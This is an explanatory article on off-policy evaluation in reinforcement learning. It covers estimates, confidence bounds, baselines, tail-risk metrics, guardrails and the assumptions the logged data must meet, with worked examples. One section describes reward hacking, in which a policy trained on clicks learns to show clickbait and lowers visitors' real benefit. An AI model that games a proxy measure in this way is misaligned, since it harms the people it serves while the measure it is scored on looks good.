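# Off-policy evaluation of a learned policy against a baseline and worst cases before deployment

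## Estimating a policy's performance without running it

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made by one rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do in each situation from the rewards that follow its actions. A hospital with a learned rule for dosing a drug usually has years of records in which doctors chose the doses, and it can use them to estimate how well the learned rule would perform before relying on it. An online shop can do the same for a new recommendation rule, using logs from the old one. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2025), in *A review of off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning*, call it one of the most fundamental topics in the field, and both statisticians and computer scientists have developed methods for it.

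An estimate of average performance doesn't show how badly the policy could do under unfavorable conditions. Developers assess that with worst-case bounds and simulated failures, which can be described in the same basic terms.

### Policy, trajectory, return and value

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, such as a patient's vital signs or a robot's sensor readings. A decision-maker takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the process by six components: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability T(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, the distribution d₀ of starting states, the reward function, and a discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1. "Markov"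 means that once the current state and action are known, earlier ones don't help predict what comes next.

Real records seldom meet the Markov condition. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) says that researchers often force problems into the model by ignoring whatever the decision-maker cannot observe. He therefore works with a more general version in which the policy receives only partial observations of the state. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, instead treats the whole recorded history as the state. The Markov condition then holds automatically, but few histories repeat.

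A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. One run of a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the complete record of states, actions and rewards: one patient's stay, for example, or one user's session. The horizon H is the number of decisions in it. With the decisions numbered from 1 to H, the probability of a particular trajectory τ is

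$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Replacing one policy with another changes only the π terms in this product. The probabilities of the starting states and transitions depend on the environment, so they stay the same. One policy's records therefore carry information about another, which importance weighting uses by comparing the two policies' probabilities for the logged actions.

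The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at decision t multiplied by γ raised to the power t − 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third decision adds 0.81 to the return; if γ is 1, early and late rewards count equally. Returns differ from one trajectory to the next even under a single policy, because chance enters both the actions and the environment's response. The value of a policy is the average over all that chance:

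$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\right].$$

𝔼 is the expected, or long-run average, result when trajectories come from running π. A policy's value depends on the environment, so the same dosing rule can have different values in different hospitals.

### An example with two decisions

Suppose that every trajectory has two decisions, each a choice between a "standard" and a "new" action. The trajectory ends in either success, with reward 1, or failure, with reward 0. There are no other rewards and no discounting, so a policy's value is its probability of success. A trajectory succeeds with probability 0.70 if neither action is "new", 0.75 if one is, and 0.80 if both are.

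The behaviour policy, which produced the logs and is still in use, picks "new" with probability 0.2 at each decision. The candidate policy, which is the learned policy being evaluated, picks it with probability 0.8. Two "new" actions therefore occur in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of trajectories under the behaviour policy and in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% under the candidate.

| "New" actions in the trajectory | Chance of success | Frequency under the behaviour policy | Frequency under the candidate |
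|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Multiplying each chance of success by its frequency and adding up gives the two values:

- behaviour policy: 0.64 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.72
- candidate: 0.04 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.78

The current policy scores 0.72, and this is the baseline the candidate must not fall below. The candidate scores six percentage points higher and should replace the current policy.

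The evaluator doesn't know the chances of success, which are facts about the environment, and has only a log of the two actions and the outcome for each past trajectory. The baseline's value is fairly easy to estimate from this log, because the share of successes among 1,000 trajectories will typically be within a percentage point or two of the true value, 0.72. The candidate's value is harder to estimate, because only about 40 of those 1,000 trajectories contain two "new" actions, while the candidate would produce about 640 such trajectories.

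### Why not simply run the candidate?

On-policy evaluation runs the policy in question and averages the returns. In the example, 1,000 trajectories under the candidate would give an estimate of its value about as precise as the log gives for the baseline. Off-policy evaluation, in Rawat's definition, estimates one policy's value using data from another. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that the candidate is also called the "target" or "evaluation" policy, and the behaviour policy is also called the "logging" policy.

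If the candidate policy is bad, somebody bears the consequences of running it. Had its true value been 0.60, the 1,000 trial trajectories would have produced about 120 fewer successes than under the policy already in use. Levine and colleagues list robotics, education and healthcare as fields where collecting fresh data is expensive, and driving and healthcare as fields where it is dangerous. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the example of a clinical trial, which cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm converges. Outcomes can also take a long time to observe. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a training programme where the outcome of interest is employment a year later. A method that waits for each result before making the next decision is hardly practical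 in that setting.

Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, observe that companies want confidence in an adaptive system before launching it, but that this is hard to get without a launch. They therefore rank the candidates on data from past randomised experiments. They treat the resulting values as forecasts for screening candidates and do not promise that the ranking will hold in use. One reason is that off-policy evaluation, as they apply it, values a fixed rule, whereas the systems they study keep learning after launch and so do not behave like the rule that was scored.

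### An estimate, a bound and a decision

An evaluation can produce a point estimate of the candidate's value, a lower confidence bound on it, or a decision to deploy. People often confuse these, and a digital-marketing problem in Thomas's dissertation shows how much they can differ. Performance was measured by click-through rate, and the policy in use had an observed rate of 0.00432. From 100,000 logged trajectories, Thomas estimated that a new policy would reach 0.00484, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.00447. He treated 0.004957 as the new policy's true rate.

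The point estimate is a single best guess, here an improvement of about 12%. It doesn't show how wrong it might be, and off-policy estimates can vary a great deal from one set of logs to another. Thomas thinks users are right to be sceptical of them for that reason. The lower confidence bound is a more cautious number, computed from the data by a procedure that overshoots the true value with probability at most δ, where δ is 0.05 for a 95% bound. In this case it supports an improvement of only 3.5%, while the actual improvement was nearly 15%. The bound is low because it is cautious, and more data would usually bring it closer to the true value.

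The 95% describes the procedure that produces the bound. If a researcher could repeat the whole exercise on many fresh sets of logs, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or below the policy's true value. Thomas describes a researcher who computes a bound of 0.8 and mistakenly tells an executive that the new policy will perform at least that well with probability 0.95. Once the data are in, the bound and the policy's true value are both fixed numbers, so the claim that the true value is at least 0.8 is either true or false.

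The decision to deploy depends on a standard that must be chosen separately from the estimate and its lower bound. A marketing team that only wants to avoid a loss deploys the policy because the lower bound, 0.00447, exceeds the baseline's 0.00432. With the same data, a team that requires a 5% gain declines because the bound is below 0.004536, even though both the estimate and the policy's true value exceed that level.

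The point estimate and the uncertainty around it can also support different decisions. Rawat recounts an analysis by Liao and colleagues of HeartSteps, a trial in which a mobile-health system sent suggestions for physical activity to 44 sedentary adults over 42 days. Using data from 37 of them, the analysts compared a policy that sends suggestions only when the person is at home or at work with a policy that sends none. The point estimate favoured the suggestions by roughly 55 steps in the half hour after each decision, or 22% of the average count. But the 95% interval for the difference, on the log scale used in the analysis, ran from −0.016 to 0.402, which includes zero. The decision to turn the suggestions on therefore depends on whether a positive estimate is enough or the whole interval must lie above zero.

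Zhao's survey *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that the evidence should match how reversible the action is. A low-stakes phone message can tolerate cautious learning in use, while a drug or a device may need firm evidence beforehand. When the data cover the candidate policy poorly, Steier advises developers to delay deployment and collect more. Choosing among many candidates adds a complication, so *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) treats evaluating each policy's risk and selecting one to deploy as separate problems.

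### Where the error comes from

Too little data is the most familiar source of error. In the two-decision example, the roughly 40 logged trajectories with two "new" actions must represent nearly two thirds of what the candidate would do. Their success rate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance fluctuation) of about 0.063, which is larger than the 0.06 difference between the two policies. With 100,000 logged trajectories, about 4,000 would be of this kind, and the standard error would drop to about 0.006. The usual lower confidence bound accounts only for this type of error.

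More data of the same kind cannot show how well a sequence of actions works if the old policy never takes that sequence. Suppose a house rule had forbidden a second "new" action, so that the log contained no trajectory with two. Even if the evaluator knew the other two success rates exactly, the candidate's value would be 0.268 + 0.64q, where q is the unknown chance of success after two "new" actions. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the value could be anything from 0.268 to 0.908, and a million more trajectories under the same rule would not narrow that range. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes the problem in recommendation and medication, where standard methods cannot evaluate an action that has only just become available or that the old policy never took. A large log can hide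 the gap because, as Zhao points out, millions of records may contain almost nothing about a rare action in a rare state.

Records can also mislead about actions that appear in them often. If staff gave the "new" action mainly to cases that looked promising, for reasons they did not write down, then the logged success rate after "new" partly reflects which cases they chose. Rawat simulated the opposite bias. Family counsellors made more home visits to families in greater need, so a naive regression of the outcome on the number of visits made visits look harmful. The resulting policy of no visits achieved 81% of the best attainable value, while visiting everyone would have achieved 94%. Methods that adjusted for the families' recorded need came close to the best policy. That adjustment would have been impossible if nobody had recorded the need, however many families the data covered.

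Finally, the environment may change after the data are collected. Thomas states that his guarantees assume it stays the same from one trajectory to the next, and he gives two examples of change: a robot wears out, or a bacterium becomes resistant to a treatment that used to work. Deployment can itself cause a change. Zhao notes that clinicians may override or ignore a recommendation, so the hospital actually runs a joint policy of software and staff that nobody has evaluated. A live trial only partly protects against such changes, because its results also come from a particular period.

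A modest change can reverse the ranking in the two-decision example. If the chance of success after two "new" actions falls from 0.80 to 0.65 after logging ends, and nothing else changes, the candidate's value drops from 0.78 to 0.684. The old policy seldom takes two "new" actions, so its value falls only from 0.72 to 0.714, and it is now the better policy. Even an evaluator with unlimited logs from the earlier period would have deployed the wrong policy. Worst-case methods deal with this by specifying in advance an uncertainty set, which is a collection of environments that might replace the logged one, and finding the candidate's lowest value across them.

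## Which metric, and which baseline

A value of 0.78 is good or bad only relative to a baseline. Developers choose among several baselines, and beating one can mean much less than beating another.

### What passing each baseline shows

The simplest baseline is a fixed threshold, such as a success rate of 0.75. Nobody has to estimate it, so it has no sampling error. A policy that meets it is good enough for the purpose behind the threshold, but may not improve on the old policy. If the patients become easier to treat, the old policy may also reach 0.75.

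Comparing the candidate with the policy in use shows whether switching would help. In the two-decision example, the candidate's 0.78 beats the current policy's 0.72, but a rule that always picks "new" would succeed in 80% of trajectories without any learning. Because a poor current policy is easy to beat, it helps to also compare the candidate with a simple rule, such as visiting every family in Rawat's simulation.

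*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned policy with three simple rules for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The rules were to choose doses at random, always give high doses or always give low doses. Using intensive-care records, the study found that the learned policy consistently had the highest estimated value across 500 resamplings of the test data. The comparison did not include the clinicians' own treatment, so it doesn't show that the learned policy would improve on existing care.

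Human performance is the obvious baseline when software would take over decisions that people make now. The developer still has to specify which people, since "human driving" could mean the average of all drivers or only attentive, sober ones. The software and the people must also be compared on similar cases, because software that receives the easier patients will look better than the doctors who treat the rest.

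A no-harm margin allows a small loss, usually because the candidate has some other advantage, such as a lower cost. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) expresses the margin as a proportion: the candidate must reach (1 + w) times the baseline's value, where w is zero or negative. With w = −0.05 and a baseline of 0.72, the candidate needs 0.684. But if a team replaces its policy ten times and each new policy loses 5% relative to the last, performance falls to about 60% of where it started. Measuring every margin from the original policy prevents this. A fixed difference works better than a proportion when returns are negative, since 0.95 × (−10) is −9.5, a stricter standard than the baseline itself.

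### The baseline is usually an estimate too

With 1,000 logged trajectories, the estimate of the current policy's success rate has a standard error of about 0.014. Suppose the true rate is 0.72 but the logged rate is 0.70. A team that treats 0.70 as exact could then accept a candidate with a true rate of 0.71, which is worse than the current policy, even if the team knew the candidate's rate perfectly.

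The team should therefore bound the difference between the two values. If the candidate's estimate has a standard error of 0.030, the baseline's has one of 0.014, and the two errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(0.030² + 0.014²), or about 0.033. Estimates from the same log are usually not independent, so the deployment test has to compare them as a pair. Cho and colleagues do this by computing a lower confidence bound directly on the candidate's value minus (1 + w) times the baseline's, which accounts for the errors in both.

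### When the mean hides harm

Suppose policy A always returns 10, while policy B returns 12 with probability 0.95 and −20 with probability 0.05. B's mean is 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 20 = 10.4, so B ranks higher on mean return. If each trajectory is a patient, B leaves 19 patients in 20 slightly better off than A would and seriously harms the other.

Two other kinds of metric describe the bad outcomes. The α-quantile, which finance calls value at risk, is the smallest return g such that at least a share α of trajectories return g or less. The median is the 50% quantile. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of trajectories. If q is the α-quantile and G is the return of a random trajectory, then

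$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = q-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,q-G)\big].$$

For B's worst 10%, q is 12. Half of that group is 32 below q, so CVaR is 12 − (0.05 × 32)/0.10 = −4.

| Metric | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10.4 |
| Median | 10 | 12 |
| 10% quantile | 10 | 12 |
| 5% quantile | 10 | −20 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | −4 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | −20 |

The 10% quantile doesn't reflect the rare disaster and would still be 12 if that return were −2,000. CVaR depends on both how bad the worst returns are and how common they are. By CVaR, A beats B for any tail smaller than 80% of trajectories. The team should choose the metric and the share α before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick whichever row of the table favours its policy.

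CVaR here measures bad luck within a single environment. It doesn't cover a change in the environment, although some worst-case methods use CVaR for that too.

### Estimating the whole distribution from logs

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate all of these metrics from logs of another policy. They start with the cumulative distribution function F(ν), the probability that a trajectory returns ν or less. The mean, the quantiles and CVaR all follow from it. Their estimate is

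$$\hat F(\nu)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\mathbf{1}\{G_i\le \nu\}.$$

Gᵢ is the return of logged trajectory i, and the indicator equals 1 if that return is at most ν and 0 otherwise. The importance weight ρᵢ is the probability of the trajectory's actions under the candidate policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. The estimate is a weighted count of the trajectories with returns of at most ν.

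Suppose B's −20 always follows one risky action, which B takes in 5% of trajectories and the behaviour policy took in 1%. Each logged trajectory with that action has a weight of 5, and the others each have a weight of about 0.96. A log of 1,000 trajectories should contain about ten with the risky action, so their weighted share is 10 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.05, which matches B's 5%.

If the log contains only six such trajectories, the estimated share is 0.03. The estimated mean rises only from 10.4 to about 10.8, but CVaR for the worst 5% rises from −20 to −7.2, because returns of 12 fill the rest of that group. The absence of four trajectories out of 1,000 therefore makes B look much safer than it is.

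Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* that this difficulty is general. They derived a lower bound on any estimator's error in the hardest problems, and this bound is 20 times as high for the worst 5% as for the mean. Because the bound falls with the square root of the number of trajectories, estimating the worst 5% as precisely as the mean could take 400 times as much data.

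The estimate also depends on whether the share of disasters is computed directly or by subtraction. In the log with six risky trajectories, the weighted share of the other 994 is 0.954, and subtracting that from 1 puts the share of disasters at 0.046. CVaR would then be about −17.5, much closer to the truth. Huang and colleagues therefore compute both estimates at each return level and keep the one with the lower estimated variance. They also combined reweighting with a learned model of the environment. In a gridworld with a cliff and in a diabetes simulator, both with 200 decisions per trajectory, the combination was more accurate than reweighting alone, though with very little data the model alone could be even more accurate.

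### Bounds on many metrics at once

To obtain bounds, Chandak and colleagues choose several return levels and compute a confidence interval for F at each. Because F never decreases as ν rises, these intervals also limit its values in between. Together they form a band that contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − δ. The lower bound on any metric is its lowest value among the curves that fit inside the band.

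Suppose that B can return only −20 or 12, and that the interval for its share of −20 returns runs from 0.03 to 0.08. This one interval gives the following bounds:

- The mean is between 9.44 and 11.04.
- CVaR for the worst 5% is between −20 and −7.2.
- The 10% quantile is 12.
- The 5% quantile could be either −20 or 12.

All four statements are true whenever the band contains the true curve, so a team can examine many metrics without weakening the guarantee. B would fail a test against A even on the mean, because 9.44 is below 10. The range for the 5% quantile is wide because quantiles can be very sensitive to errors in F. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) explains that a small error in F causes at most a proportionate error in metrics such as the mean and CVaR, but that quantiles have no such limit.

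The method requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities and sufficient overlap between the two policies. Lower bounds on the mean and on CVaR also require the lowest possible return, because the calculation must assign that return as much probability as the data allow. Chandak and colleagues can allow for a changed environment by widening the band by ε at every return level. But if ε is 0.05, the lower bound on CVaR for the worst 5% is just the lowest possible return.

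The tests used a diabetes simulator, a simulated recommender system and a gridworld where the policy sees only part of the state. Across 30 trials, the estimates closely matched the true distribution and the metrics derived from it. The bounds on the mean were competitive with those from a method designed only for the mean, and the bounds on the variance sometimes needed a tenth of the data that a specialised method did. Bounds on CVaR and the variance took more data to tighten than bounds on the median. Bootstrapping, which recomputes the estimate on many resampled copies of the log, gave much tighter bounds but without guaranteed coverage.

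These conditions were fairly easy for reweighting because the behaviour policies mixed the candidate policy with random choice, and the candidate's share was at least half, so the logs covered its actions well. When users' interests drifted over time in the recommender system, bounds that didn't account for the drift failed to contain the true future distribution. A version that forecast the trend did better.

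More recent methods train neural networks to predict the distribution. Kuang and colleagues proved that, under assumptions about data coverage and smoothness, their network can learn the whole distribution at the same rate as standard methods learn the mean. But their measure of error averages over all quantiles, so it can be small even when the error in the tail is large. If a method estimates B's share of disasters as 0.03 when it is 0.05, the average error across quantiles is only 0.64, while the error in CVaR for the worst 5% is 12.8. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that confidence bounds on quantiles become extremely wide in the tails, where few returns fall.

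### Several requirements at once

A new policy may have to improve one outcome without damaging others. If we add the outcomes into a single score, a large gain in one can hide a loss in another. Cho and colleagues separate a goal, which the algorithm tries to maximise, from guardrails, each with its own no-harm margin. Their algorithm counts as safe if the policy it returns meets every guardrail with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate.

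They applied it to text messages sent by a large consumer technology company. A randomised trial had assigned users to one of two treatments with equal probability and recorded user retention and the cost of the messages. The new policy had to raise retention without increasing costs by more than 50%. Constructing the 2,949 candidate policies had used most of the trial's 1.2 million records, which left about 13,000 for choosing and evaluating one.

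With so many candidates and such noisy data, the policy that looks best probably benefited from chance. One standard remedy is to choose a policy on part of the data and test it on the rest, which leaves less data for each step. Another is the Bonferroni correction, which widens the bounds enough to cover all 2,949 candidates. SNPL uses the full dataset to shortlist policies, adding random noise to their scores so that no single record has much influence on which ones are chosen. The final bounds therefore need only a modest correction for reusing the data. If no shortlisted policy passes, the algorithm returns the baseline.

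At about 12,000 records, the version of SNPL with guarantees for any sample size returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Its average gain was also 150% larger, and none of the policies it returned broke a requirement. The Bonferroni correction also returned no policies that broke a requirement, but data splitting did when it used large-sample approximations with too little data. With 500 records or fewer, one data-splitting method had an error rate as high as 44%, when the permitted rate was 10%.

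The researchers created these runs by resampling the same 13,000 records, and they scored the policies against estimated values. The results therefore show that SNPL selects well from noisy data, but nobody tested the selected policies on new users. SNPL can also do worse than the Bonferroni correction. On synthetic data where the differences between policies were easier to detect, SNPL returned a new policy in 20% of runs with 2,500 candidates, while the Bonferroni correction returned one in 54%. SNPL handles only single decisions, so evaluating a course of treatment would need different bounds.

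Guardrails can also protect subgroups. If a policy raises the success rate by one percentage point for 90% of people and lowers it by five points for the rest, the overall rate still rises by 0.4 points. To guard the smaller group, an evaluator can count successes only among its members and record zero for everyone else. The group's share of the population is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of a proportional comparison. The main difficulty is sample size. A tenth of 13,000 records is 1,300, so the standard error for the group is about three times as large as for the whole population.

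### When the reward is the wrong measure

All of these metrics depend on what the log records as the reward. Suppose that a website shows each visitor one item and logs the clicks, while what matters is the benefit to the visitor:

| Item | Share under the old policy | Clicks | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Useful | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Clickbait | 5% | 2 | −1 |

Under the old policy, clicks look like a reasonable proxy for benefit, with a correlation of about 0.38. A policy trained to maximise clicks will always show clickbait, which raises average clicks from 0.55 to 2 and lowers average benefit from 0.40 to −1. Off-policy evaluation would estimate clicks correctly, because the log includes clickbait, and more data would only make the team more confident in the wrong policy. CVaR wouldn't help either, because every visitor clicks twice, so even the worst 5% of trajectories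 look excellent.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this reward hacking and defines it relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. In a driving example, the base policy is typical human driving. Like any comparison with an incumbent, this definition is lenient when the base policy is poor.

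A correlation measured in the log is weak evidence about a candidate that behaves very differently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes keeping the learned policy close to the reference policy when the proxy is weak. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead corrects the reward function, and proves under its assumptions that optimising the repaired version yields a policy no worse than the reference.

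Faulty rewards are also common in published research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight sanity checks to the reward functions in 19 publications and found several widespread problems.

If the website had also recorded benefit, a guardrail on it would have rejected the clickbait policy, since −1 is far below the old policy's 0.40. But no off-policy method can estimate an outcome that nobody recorded, so the website would first have to measure benefit, for example by surveying a random sample of visitors.

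## What must be true of the logged data

Even when a log records the right outcome, it reveals a candidate's value only under further conditions. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, state the problem in terms of potential outcomes, the returns that a trajectory would have had under each possible sequence of actions. In the two-decision example, every trajectory has four potential returns, one for each sequence of "standard" and "new". The log shows only the return for the sequence that staff chose, so the evaluator has to learn about the other three from other trajectories. That takes five premises:

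1. The behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action that the candidate may take (overlap).
2. Given the recorded history, the logged actions did not depend on unrecorded causes of the outcome (sequential ignorability).
3. The environment stays the same throughout the log and after deployment (stationarity).
4. The actions in one trajectory do not affect the outcome of another (no interference).
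5. The records are complete and correct.

If all five hold, the candidate's value is a weighted average of the logged returns:

$$V(\pi_e)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[G\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid h_t)}\right].$$

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, π_e is the candidate policy, G is the return and h_t is the recorded history before decision t. The product is the importance weight. Importance sampling estimates the candidate's value by averaging the weighted returns in the log.

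### Actions the old policy never took

Overlap means that π_b(a|h) is above zero whenever π_e(a|h) is, for every history h that the candidate can reach. Evaluating a candidate that never prescribes a drug therefore requires no data on that drug. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi et al., 2026) describes a stricter condition, full support, which requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking every action in every situation.

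The house rule that forbids a second "new" action violates overlap because it keeps 64% of the candidate's trajectories out of the logged data. Those trajectories contribute zero to the importance sampling estimate, so it converges to 0.268 instead of 0.78.

This error is at least in a safe direction. In an appendix, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that missing support can only lower the expected estimate when returns are never negative. The importance weight cancels the behaviour policy's probability of each trajectory and puts the candidate's in its place, so the expected estimate is

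$$V(\pi_e)-\sum_{\tau\ \text{missing}}p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\,G(\tau),$$

where the sum covers the trajectories that the candidate can produce and the behaviour policy cannot. If no return is negative, the sum isn't either. A lower confidence bound on the expected estimate is then also a valid lower bound on the candidate's value. In the example, a safety test would reject a good candidate, but missing support could not make it accept a bad one.

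The proof fails if returns can be negative. If the evaluator scores a success as 0 and a failure as −1, the ranking of policies stays the same. The candidate's true value becomes −0.22, but the estimate converges to 0.04 × (−0.30) + 0.32 × (−0.25) = −0.092. The estimate is too high because each missing trajectory counts as 0, the best possible score. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1. This requires a correct lower limit on the return, even after actions that nobody has tried.

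Comparisons can also go wrong when the log covers the baseline poorly. Suppose a team uses the house-rule log to compare two simple rules, always "standard" and always "new". The estimate for always "new" is 0 because no logged trajectory follows that rule. Always "standard" therefore appears better by 0.70, when it is actually worse by 0.10. Underestimating the baseline makes the improvement look too large. This problem doesn't arise when the baseline is the policy that produced the log, since the log covers that policy's actions.

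The protection also disappears if the evaluator divides by the total weight instead of the number of trajectories, which is a common way to reduce the estimate's variance. The average weight in the house-rule log is 0.36, so the estimate converges to 0.268 / 0.36 = 0.744. If two "new" actions always failed, the candidate's true value would be only 0.268, but it would appear to beat the current rule, which succeeds in about 72% of trajectories.

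Overlap fails most completely when the old policy was a fixed rule that always made the same choice in the same situation. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) addresses this problem for the pretrial risk assessments that courts use. Its method finds the range of values consistent with the data and chooses the policy with the best worst case, which limits the probability of doing worse than the existing rule.

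An evaluator can narrow such a range only by assuming something about how untried actions relate to ones the old policy took. Kishimoto and colleagues use the features of new actions, which the old policy never took in any situation, to predict their rewards. For example, a website may have shown thumbnails with a man, a child or a small centred title, but never all three together. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the expected reward, the evaluator can work out the expected reward of the new combination from the rewards of the earlier thumbnails.

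In the two-decision example, the success rate is 0.70 with no "new" action and 0.75 with one, so this reasoning would give 0.80 with two. That happens to be correct, but the house-rule log would look the same if two "new" actions interacted badly and succeeded only 20% of the time. Kishimoto and colleagues therefore allow for some interactions between features, which places stronger requirements on the log. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, their method selected new actions while keeping overall performance satisfactory.

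### How a hidden cause makes a useless action look good

Sequential ignorability means that, given the recorded history, the logged action is independent of the potential outcomes. If U is everything relevant that the log omits, the condition holds when π_b(a|h, u) = π_b(a|h) for every u. Doctors easily break this condition because they also act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, much of which is never recorded. Namkoong and colleagues point out that even automated policies at technology companies depend on unlogged features.

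They show how much damage this can do with an example in which the actions have no effect. In medical terms, a hidden cause U equals 1 in half of the patients and 0 in the others. Patients with U = 1 recover and the others don't, whatever the doctors do, so every policy has a value of 0.5. At each decision, doctors choose "new" with probability √Γ/(1 + √Γ) if U = 1 and 1/(1 + √Γ) if U = 0, where Γ measures the strength of the hidden influence. If Γ is 1, doctors treat both groups alike. If Γ is 4, they choose "new" two thirds of the time for patients who will recover and one third of the time for the rest.

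Among patients who received "new" at all H decisions, recoveries outnumber failures by Γ^(H/2) to 1. With Γ = 4 that is 2^H to 1, so the distortion doubles with every decision. An evaluator who assumes ignorability would take the recovery rate of these patients as the value of always choosing "new":

| Decisions | Recoveries per failure after only "new" | Estimated value, always "new" | Estimated value, always "standard" | True value of both |
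|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

A log of a million trajectories with ten decisions each would contain about 8,680 in which doctors always chose "new", and only eight or nine of those patients would not have recovered. The confidence interval would be very narrow and far from 0.5.

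These estimates use the probability of each action given the earlier ones. Suppose the evaluator instead uses a probability of 1/2 for every action, because doctors choose "new" half the time overall. The estimate for always choosing "new" then converges to (4/3)^H / 2, which is about 8.9 for ten decisions. A recovery rate cannot exceed 1, so this evaluator would at least notice that something was wrong.

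Even a weak influence can cause a large error over many decisions. If Γ is 1.21, doctors choose "new" 52.4% of the time for patients who will recover and 47.6% for the others, a difference few people would notice. After ten decisions, the estimated value of always choosing "new" is 0.72, and after twenty it is 0.87.

No test on the log can detect the error in the table. A second hospital could have no hidden cause, with actions that determine the chance of recovery and doctors whose choices depend on their earlier ones. With suitable probabilities, the two hospitals would produce exactly the same distribution of records, even though always choosing "new" is worth 0.999 in one and 0.5 in the other.

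The distortion compounds in this example because the hidden cause influences every decision. Namkoong and colleagues think that in many real settings a hidden cause mainly affects one decision. In sepsis care, for example, an undiagnosed heart condition can delay the sepsis diagnosis and therefore the first antibiotics, while later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. Assuming that the hidden cause mainly affects one decision makes it possible to put useful bounds on the candidate's value. This assumption comes from medical knowledge, including a conversation with an emergency physician.

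Confounding, which is distortion by common causes of action and outcome, can produce convincing results. In a study of 129,000 stroke patients, a standard off-policy evaluation estimated that a learned policy for drugs against blood clots improved the outcome by 0.0069 on the study's reward scale, with a 95% interval from 0.0001 to 0.014. Adding an intermediate reward raised the estimated gain to 0.0101 and lowered the p-value to 0.0002. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) attributes the apparent gain to confounding. A small p-value doesn't rule out confounding, because it only measures how easily chance could have produced the result.

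### When the environment changes

Stationarity requires the starting situations, transition probabilities and rewards to stay the same throughout the log and after deployment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds that how the policy observes the situation and how its choices turn into actions can also change. For example, a hospital might buy monitors that give higher readings or pumps that round doses.

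A change in the mix of patients can by itself reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the candidate succeeds with 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones, while the current policy succeeds with 80% and 65%. If 80% of logged cases were mild, the candidate has the higher overall success rate, 82% to 77%. If the share of mild cases later falls to 40%, the candidate has the lower rate, 66% to 71%, although neither policy has become less effective for mild or severe cases. An evaluator whose log includes severity can recalculate both rates for the new mix, but only after learning what that mix is.

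Changes during the logging period can also mislead. For example, a log might cover two years with equal numbers of patients, in which the "new" action makes no difference to recovery. In the first year, staff use it for 10% of patients, and 60% of all patients recover. In the second, they use it for 90%, and better nursing raises recovery to 80%. Pooling the years gives a recovery rate of 78% after "new" and 62% after "standard". Using each year's own action probabilities correctly gives 70% for both. But that is an average over two past years, and the recovery rate in the third year may be quite different.

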